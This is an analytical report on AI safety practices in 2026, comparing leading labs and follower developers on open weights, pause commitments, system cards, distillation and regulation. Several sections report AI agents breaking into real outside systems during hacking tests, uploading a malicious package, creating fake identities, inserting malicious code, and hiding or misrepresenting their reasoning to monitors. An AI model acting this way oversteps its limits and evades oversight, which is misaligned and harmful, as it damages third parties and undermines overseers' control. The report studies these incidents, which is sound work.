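Defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own computers, which matters when the data is too sensitive to send to another company. The winners of a US government competition to find and repair software flaws with AI trained their own model for the job. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes two classifiers, built from gpt-oss, that check text against a policy the user supplies. A small company that hosts an open model could use them to do some of the filtering that the original developer can't provide.

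Whether defenders gain more than attackers is uncertain. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to guard against all of them. He cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term. Defenders also have to trust an unreliable tool with the systems they are protecting, whereas an attacker can try again when the tool fails.

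Vetted access to a closed model could give defenders much of the same help with less risk. But the developer decides who counts as a defender, and a hospital in a poor country may be less likely to get approval than a large American bank. This concern is part of a wider argument that open weights keep control over AI from concentrating in a few companies and governments. People who see such concentration as a potential catastrophe in itself may reasonably accept some additional risk of misuse to avoid it.

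### Do outside audits lead to fixes?

An audit makes a model safer only if somebody acts on it, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't happen automatically. Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often outsiders' findings lead to fixes in open-weight models. Three of the better-documented cases from 2026 had different outcomes.

An old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro even though the flaw was publicly known. It is unclear how much DeepSeek repaired after FAR.AI's tests in May, because the August version's safety scores still fell sharply under attack without added guardrails. Moonshot came closest to a fix when it reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro after British and American government testers had reported on Kimi K3. Their report may have prompted the change, though Moonshot had its own reasons to worry about the model's hacking ability.

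Three cases are too few to estimate a rate. Open weights make a model easier to audit, but they also make it harder to act on the findings. Even Moonshot's change did not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded. OpenAI, by contrast, could correct a serious fault in GPT-4o for every user at once, and outsiders had found that fault without having the weights.

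## How firm the leading laboratories' own caution is

A company's power to correct or withdraw a model protects people only if the company will use that power when doing so is expensive. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted or delayed models they could have sold. But the leading laboratories have also weakened their promises to pause, and their models have broken into real organizations' computers during tests.

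### Models the leaders held back

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. The Future of Life Institute records that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. The model also wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company's announcement, describes added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds. Since then it has been harder to tell voluntary caution from compliance with the government, so the April decision is better evidence of what Anthropic does by choice.

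These safeguards have a commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that critics found the first versions of Fable and Mythos too quick to refuse, and that Anthropic designed its September updates partly in response. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. OpenAI accepted a similar commercial cost with GPT-6 Astra. It limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers and warned other customers that its filters might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

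Z.ai's gradual release of GLM-5.3 is probably the closest a follower has come to this, though it ended with a public download. Alibaba kept a more powerful version of its flagship closed, but a closed model can still be on general sale. Followers do have less reason to hold a model back, because defenders have already had their head start by the time a follower catches up.

### Promises to pause

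Anthropic's original scaling policy, from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The company dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the new text, Anthropic recommends strict protections for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

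What remains is a set of promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic lists three situations, and the fourth row below shows the one it leaves out:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
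| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong protections | To match or exceed those protections, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak protections | Nothing specific |

People who worry about careless followers expect the fourth situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its list doesn't cover, but it could keep that promise and still decide not to pause. A single follower with a comparable model and poor safeguards is enough to make the first two rows no longer apply to Anthropic.

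Those two rows haven't applied yet. Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean a model past its threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached that threshold. The company still promises to keep its current protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever its competitors do. The research organization GovAI, whose first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative, confirms in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any existing protection.

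Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new policy. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness. And some of the protections it had planned for later models were probably more than any single company could achieve. For example, the think tank RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". An executive said more bluntly, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

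The third reason is the strongest. Anthropic had left the safeguards for its higher danger levels largely undefined, so the old promise committed it to requirements that nobody had written. It could have written easy requirements and technically kept the promise. Instead, it admitted the problem and added regular risk reports, some of which outside experts must review. But the company gave up the promise before any competitor had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

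OpenAI's change is harder to judge. Its 2023 framework allowed release only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and further development only if that risk was "high" or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's abilities and requires safeguards to match. OpenAI may release a model with "High" ability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A capable model with good filters might have passed under either version, because the old "medium" limit applied to risk after safeguards, while the new "High" rating applies to ability. The larger concession is a new clause about competitors.

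The Future of Life Institute says that Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, has weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute asks Google to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments" and says it is unclear who inside the company could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Semafor reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

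All three leaders now say they would support a pause under certain conditions. According to the institute, several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, would have to agree to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None of the leaders has offered to stop first. Chinese developers could therefore prevent such a pause by declining.

### How a follower can lower a leader's standard

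OpenAI's clause allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

If a follower published the weights of a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen, OpenAI could argue that its own biology filters prevent little harm, since an attacker would use the other model. That argument becomes more convincing if the follower has been less careful. The requirement to remain more protective than the follower would do little to constrain OpenAI, because almost any filter is more protective than none.

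The duty to announce the change is a better check, but competitors' releases can influence OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause. The company's internal safety committee considers the risk already present from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's release with weak safeguards could therefore make an ordinary safeguard look less necessary.

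OpenAI says the conditions are meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the revised framework, and that some praised OpenAI for publishing its policy voluntarily. When OpenAI explained its release of Astra, it cited its own safeguards rather than the clause.

These clauses can apply to competition from other leading laboratories as well as from followers. A careless release by xAI or Google could trigger OpenAI's clause, and one by OpenAI could affect Anthropic's promises. Competition can also improve safeguards, since Anthropic promises to try to match competitors' better ones when they are affordable. That promise is weaker than the others because it doesn't require any delay.

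### Late system cards

In 2025 the leading laboratories sometimes failed to publish test results on time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, about three weeks before publishing its model card. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) noted that month that critics were already accusing OpenAI of lowering its safety standards.

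These lapses are poor evidence about the leaders' current practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on the day of the model's release. Its change log lists later corrections, including one to medical scores and a warning that observing no failures doesn't prove the model is reliable. This is more open than many of the unannounced revisions Zhu found in companies' safety frameworks.

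California, New York and the EU have also begun to require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). A leading laboratory that publishes its safety policy today may therefore be obeying the law rather than showing unusual care.

### Tests that reached real systems

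The lapses of 2026 were more serious. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the agents also breached OpenAI's internal systems. Later in the summer, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered real outside systems in four incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections.

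*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's own account, explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic blamed the error only partly. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

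Tests by UK AISI produced a worse case. Axios reports that the institute documented 19 unauthorized actions, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Two of the actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest involved Mythos 5. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, Mythos 5 attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person, so a mistaken belief that the target was imaginary can't fully explain what the model did. The institute had turned off the model's hacking safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers would not have had the same version.

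In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admits that before the Hugging Face break-in it did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools. It also believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI protected outsiders better from its customers' use of its models than from its own use of them.

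Followers' apparently cleaner records may mean little, because a company that never gives its model a difficult hacking test can't have an accident during one, and a weaker model might not manage to break out. Meta, a follower, had a similar incident. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) recounts Meta's disclosure that one of its models had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company made a configuration error. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are also the four companies in the AI Safety Index that published results on all the main kinds of dangerous capability.

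The leaders' containment failed repeatedly within a few months, with models they already knew could hack. But the incidents don't show that leaders contain their models worse than followers do. The companies also don't deserve all the credit for disclosure, since the victims and outside testers would have known about some of the incidents anyway.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

A few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to apply a rule that it had never used. Its framework says that if a model reaches the Critical level in hacking, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that Astra, then still in development, might have reached that level. OpenAI's posts describe what happened next:

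| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold but continued smaller-scale training |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new safety and security requirements |
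| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, at first to a limited group |

Whether this satisfied the rule depends on how strictly one reads it. OpenAI slowed development but continued smaller-scale work after it knew that Astra might be Critical. In its defence, it did not give Astra that rating until September, and by then it had introduced the new requirements.

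The framework also says OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August the company was still planning that revision. By 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI worked out the requirements when it already had a model that needed to meet them, so nobody outside the company could compare Astra with a Critical standard written in advance.

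OpenAI's precautions were substantial. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. The system continuously scans the model's internal activity, and staff must pause a task if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

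OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging but doesn't prove it would behave as well outside such tests, especially since models can recognise them.

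That August, Anthropic instead concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios called this a reversal of OpenAI's and Anthropic's usual roles.

### Doubts inside the companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They describe models far more powerful than the public ones, which have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

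Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will choose profit over safety. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) in September gave commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as the reasons for continuing.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks. It added that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

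More than two dozen sources show that the concern extends beyond a few people who resigned, but they don't establish what share of employees hold it. Readers also can't examine the internal tests. Still, the sources are closer to the evidence than outside graders are, and their account fits what the companies have disclosed about the summer's break-ins.

Anthropic's reply also applies to its own practice. In August it described an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to sell but used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Holding back such a model protects the public from malicious customers. It protects less against misbehavior by the model itself, because the company still uses the model internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also used internally.

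### A narrower gap or a lower standard?

Leading laboratories and their followers now differ less in what they promise. DeepSeek has never published a promise to pause, and Anthropic's promise would no longer bind it in a close race with a careless rival. There is therefore good reason to rely less on the leaders' written policies in such a race.

The leading laboratories still act more cautiously than the followers. Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI delayed valuable training to improve its security. No follower has publicly documented restraint on that scale. A break-in by OpenAI's agents does not excuse DeepSeek for releasing a model whose safeguards an old, public jailbreak could defeat.

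The incidents and the employees' doubts mostly weaken the leading laboratories as a standard for judging followers. A follower that matched the leaders would be more careful than most followers are now, but it might still be unable to control a dangerous model.

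## Whether rank, openness, country or law explains the difference

Followers differ from the leading laboratories in more than rank, so a safety gap between the two groups doesn't show that being behind makes a company careless. A company that trails may skip safety work to catch up. A company that publishes its weights can't filter or monitor most use of its model, and may come to regard safety as its users' job. Countries differ in their laws and in which dangers their officials worry about. Companies also differ in how much money they have and who runs them, and some executives doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe.

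### Nine companies are too few

In the AI Safety Index of July 2026, the three leading laboratories took the top three of nine places. If rank were unrelated to grades, this would happen by chance one time in 84, so the association is probably real. But all three are American and rich, and none publishes the weights of its best model, so these traits, rather than rank, may explain the grades.

Meta and xAI are the only followers in the Index that, like the leaders, are American and have closed flagships. The leaders' average score is 1.33 points above theirs and 1.56 points above the average for all six followers, so most of the gap remains when country and openness are the same. However, this result depends on only two followers, whose scores differ by 0.67 points. The average scores of American and Chinese followers differ by only 0.25 points.

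A statistical model of the four causes would have to estimate four effects and a baseline from nine grades, so regrading one company could change the result. Comparing pairs of similar companies, or one company before and after its circumstances changed, is more informative.

Anthropic was still a follower when it published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and its best model trailed OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. A follower publishing first doesn't fit a general rule that followers are less careful. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so they were concerned about it before their company became a leading lab.

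### xAI and Meta

xAI can afford any test that the leaders run. It promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, produced a draft that month, and then missed its own deadline for finishing it. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly. The card and the finished framework came out about six weeks later. Grok 4.1, in November, had a card from the start.

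Pressure to catch up is a poor explanation for why xAI published Grok 4's card late. The model was at or near the top of several public benchmarks when it came out, and xAI was about as close to the frontier as it has ever been.

The scandal over sexualized images began at the end of December 2025, when users of X, xAI's social network, asked Grok to undress people in photographs. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying customers. About a week later, it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. The EU opened its own investigation later that month.

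xAI ran the image generator on its own computers, so it could filter requests and ban accounts, but it used these powers late. The episode says little about how xAI would handle a model that could help make a weapon, but it does show that keeping a model closed protects people only if the company uses the control it has kept. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI in 2026. The company could have corrected them by answering the institute's survey.

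Meta moved in the opposite direction. In mid-2025 it had published no figures from its tests of Llama 4. That summer it reorganized its AI work under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, its first closed flagship model. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with explaining in more detail, in its framework, how it identifies risks and how an attack might unfold. Meta also added provisions on loss of control and extended its rewards for reporting flaws to cover catastrophic risks. But reviewers accused it of suppressing dissent, in part by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

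Meta got new leadership, closed its flagship model and moved closer to the frontier within about a year, and California's new AI law took effect during that time, so it is hard to say which change mattered. When Meta published weights again in October 2026, with Muse Spark Open, it evaluated the open model separately and released a model card the same day. This is weak evidence that closing its models was not what made Meta test them.

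### Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba

Mistral came last in the Index although it is based in the region with the most demanding AI law. It is much smaller than Google, but it raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 and could pay for a basic set of dangerous-capability evaluations. Thinking Machines, another start-up that publishes weights, tested Inkling for severe risks.

The attitude of Mistral's leadership toward risk is the more likely explanation. According to the Future of Life Institute, the leadership "consistently downplays" the risks of frontier AI and at times dismisses them. A company that doesn't believe in a danger has little reason to pay for tests of it, whatever the company's rank.

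Z.ai and DeepSeek are both Chinese companies that publish the weights of their flagship models, but Z.ai scored 0.88 in the Index and DeepSeek 0.47. Reviewers considered Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers and found that it had some arrangements for responding to incidents and limiting risks from its internal use of AI. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also resisted jailbreaks better in tests than DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

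DeepSeek may since have overtaken Z.ai on outside testing. In November 2026 it let Concordia AI publish an assessment of V4 Pro that DeepSeek couldn't edit, whereas Z.ai had told the Future of Life Institute earlier that year that it commissioned no outside tests before release. Neither company changed its country or its policy on weights, so country and openness can't explain the change.

Having plenty of money isn't enough to ensure strong safety practices. Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, scored about the same as Z.ai, a far smaller business. A lack of money may still limit what some start-ups do.

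That leaves leadership as the best explanation for differences between similar companies. It is also the hardest to test, because any difference the other three don't explain is easily attributed to it. The evidence is better for Mistral, whose executives have stated their views, than for DeepSeek, whose executives rarely speak in public.

### What Amazon published with Ergo

Amazon had a severe-risk policy long before it released Ergo. The *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, written with feedback from METR, covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking and automated AI research. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that exceeds the framework's danger thresholds unless suitable safeguards are in place. It has published reports on two of its hosted models, Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite. Nova 2.0 Lite went on sale on 2 December 2025, and Amazon published its report on the model, *Evaluating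 Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, in January.

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo with a model card and its own licence. In the launch announcement, Amazon compares Ergo with twelve other models and concentrates on coding and office work. Ergo scored 20.5 on an internal test of very long programming tasks, against 7.3 for GPT-5.5. On a public test of scientific computing it scored 21.3, against 6.3. These scores indicate that Ergo can work through long technical tasks without help, as a serious cyberattack would require, although the tests don't measure danger.

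The licence forbids users from deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. A day after the release, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Amazon Ergo* that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face. Amazon can take legal action against a business that offers such a version, but the licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

Size is a more practical obstacle, because the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and, as Cornelißen notes, needs at least four or eight of the newest data-centre chips, depending on the type. It won't run on a home computer, but anyone with enough money can rent the machines. A licence and a table of coding scores don't show what a skilled attacker could do with Ergo. Amazon's published record on severe risks is therefore stronger for Nova, whose weights it keeps, than for Ergo, which it has given away.

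### Does distillation copy ability without safeguards?

Followers can use distillation to gain ability faster than they build protections. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probability that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually can't see these probabilities.

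Companies routinely use the method on their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the US government defends such uses but objects to covertly copying someone else's model.

Moonshot has faced prominent accusations of distilling Anthropic's models. In February 2026, Anthropic linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic said that hundreds of fake accounts had been used to extract Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using tools. Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) reports that on 22 July, six days after the launch of Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios wrote that the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it. He also accused the company of switching between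 methods of access to avoid detection.

China's commerce ministry replied several days later that the American accusations lacked a factual basis and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models, DW reported. Its reply did not address the details of Moonshot's training.

The dates limit how much the alleged copying could explain. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, and the government suspended it within days. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July. If Moonshot did copy Fable, it probably had only a few weeks, which is enough to influence the last stages of training but not to build a model from scratch. The exchanges that Anthropic reported in February involved earlier Claude models, so they don't confirm the later claim about Fable.

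Distillation can pass on some safeguards but not others. The student can't acquire the filters around the teacher, because they are separate programs on the servers that host the teacher. It can learn to refuse if the answers collected from the teacher include refusals, but a developer who wants a more capable model has an obvious reason to remove those. Training on the teacher's answers may also weaken refusals the student already has.

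Filters can still slow the spread of a particular skill, if The Decoder is right about why Kimi K3 lagged in hacking. The protection is only partial, because a student model that improves at programming will probably also get somewhat better at finding software flaws.

Even a perfect copy of Claude might have been permissive about hacking, because CAISI's tests suggest that Claude's protection in this area depends more on filters than on trained refusals. A distilled model that behaved the same way, with weights free to download, would help attackers whom Anthropic's filters normally stop. Distillation is therefore one way in which being behind could lead to weaker protection, but this isn't inevitable, because a follower that saves money by copying abilities can spend some of it on testing.

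### Which followers the law reaches

California, New York and the EU all use training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, to decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

| Law | Thresholds | Main duties | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents | No exemption |
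| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | No exemption |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and summarize its training data; above the threshold, also test it, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Exempt from some documentation below the threshold |

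Californian and New York law mainly require disclosure. A large company must publish a framework and follow it, but it largely decides what the framework requires. A smaller company whose model crosses California's compute threshold has to publish only basic information about the model, not a framework or a summary of catastrophic risks. EU law also requires developers above its threshold to test their models.

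Meta, Amazon and xAI, with their affiliated companies, easily pass the revenue test. Whether a particular model passes the compute test is less obvious. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters that work on each token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. Cornelißen reports that Ergo uses 55 billion parameters per token. On that basis, it would reach the thresholds at these amounts of training data:

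- EU: 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 55 billion) ≈ 30 trillion tokens
- California: 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 55 billion) ≈ 300 trillion tokens

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If Amazon used a similar amount for Ergo, the model would be subject to the EU's strictest duties but fall well short of California's compute threshold, unless later stages of training used far more compute. California might then not require any report on a model that beats GPT-5.5 on Amazon's own coding tests. Compute thresholds identify powerful models only roughly, and efficient followers are the developers most likely to fall below them.

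Distillation makes the problem worse, because a student model can gain ability with much less training than its teacher needed. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

The EU's exemption for open models covers only those trained with no more than 10²⁵ operations and released under a free and open licence. Ergo's licence requires hosting companies with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate contract. The European Commission's guidance treats that kind of condition as incompatible with the exemption, so Amazon probably couldn't rely on the exemption even if Ergo were below the threshold.

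EU law also covers foreign companies that offer models in Europe, even free of charge. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a fine is a serious threat to Meta but a weaker one to a Chinese start-up with few assets in Europe. The Commission also could not remove the start-up's weights from the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

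### Has the law changed what followers do?

The timing suggests that the law has changed developers' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute observes that Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The leading laboratories did too, which suggests a common cause such as the law, though criticism and more capable models may also have contributed.

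In a smaller example, Amazon last updated the public summary of Nova 2 Lite's training data on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026). AIAL, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave the summary 88% for transparency. The timing might be a coincidence, and a description of training data doesn't show whether the model can help with a weapon.

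Mistral is the strongest counterexample to the legal explanation. European law applies to it at home, yet it had published no framework when the panel graded it. The law can require Mistral to send documents to regulators without requiring it to publish them in full, so its practice may have improved in ways outsiders can't see. Chinese pre-release rules are limited in a different way because they mostly concern other risks.

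Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025 and then improved more than any other follower in the Index, so a company's willingness to sign a code seems to be a poor guide to what it will do a year later.

### Do followers catch up later?

If followers adopted the leaders' precautions after a short delay, their current lapses would matter less. Some have adopted them:

| Practice | Early example | Later example from a follower | Delay |
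|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | Meta and Amazon, February 2025 | 17 months |
| System card with dangerous-capability tests | OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | xAI's Grok 4, August 2025 | 29 months |
| Outside tests for severe risks in a system card | OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | Tencent's Hy4, November 2026 | 44 months |
| Testing a deliberately modified open model | OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025 | Thinking Machines' Inkling, July 2026 | 11 months |
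| Training a model to be worse at hacking | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 7 months |
| Giving vetted security partners access first | Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4 months |

The recent delays are shorter, but the comparison is biased toward short delays. A practice that Anthropic introduced in April 2026 can't have a delay of 29 months yet, and the table leaves out every practice that followers have ignored. DeepSeek still had no framework more than three years after Anthropic published one. The followers also did less than the leaders in some of these cases. Z.ai, for example, went on to publish its weights, while Anthropic withheld those of Mythos Preview.

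Even the shorter delays in adopting precautions can be too long. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by about three months in general ability and six or seven months in hacking, so a precaution that follows a year later comes after the ability it is meant to contain. Z.ai's gradual release came in time by this measure, but Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights before reducing the model's hacking ability.

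Some followers' scores in the Index have also fallen. xAI's score nearly halved in the year to July 2026, and the company stopped answering the survey. DeepSeek's score rose and then fell back. Such declines should be rare if followers' safety practices simply improved with time.

Outside pressure seems to explain the improvements better than time does. xAI published its Grok 4 card after public criticism, and Moonshot changed its model after two governments had tested the previous one. Thorbecke attributes the recent changes in China partly to pressure from officials. Outsiders cannot rule out in any of these cases that the company had already planned the change. But if pressure is the cause, followers will catch up mainly on what outsiders can see, such as system cards and refusals, and more slowly on private testing and willingness to hold a model back.
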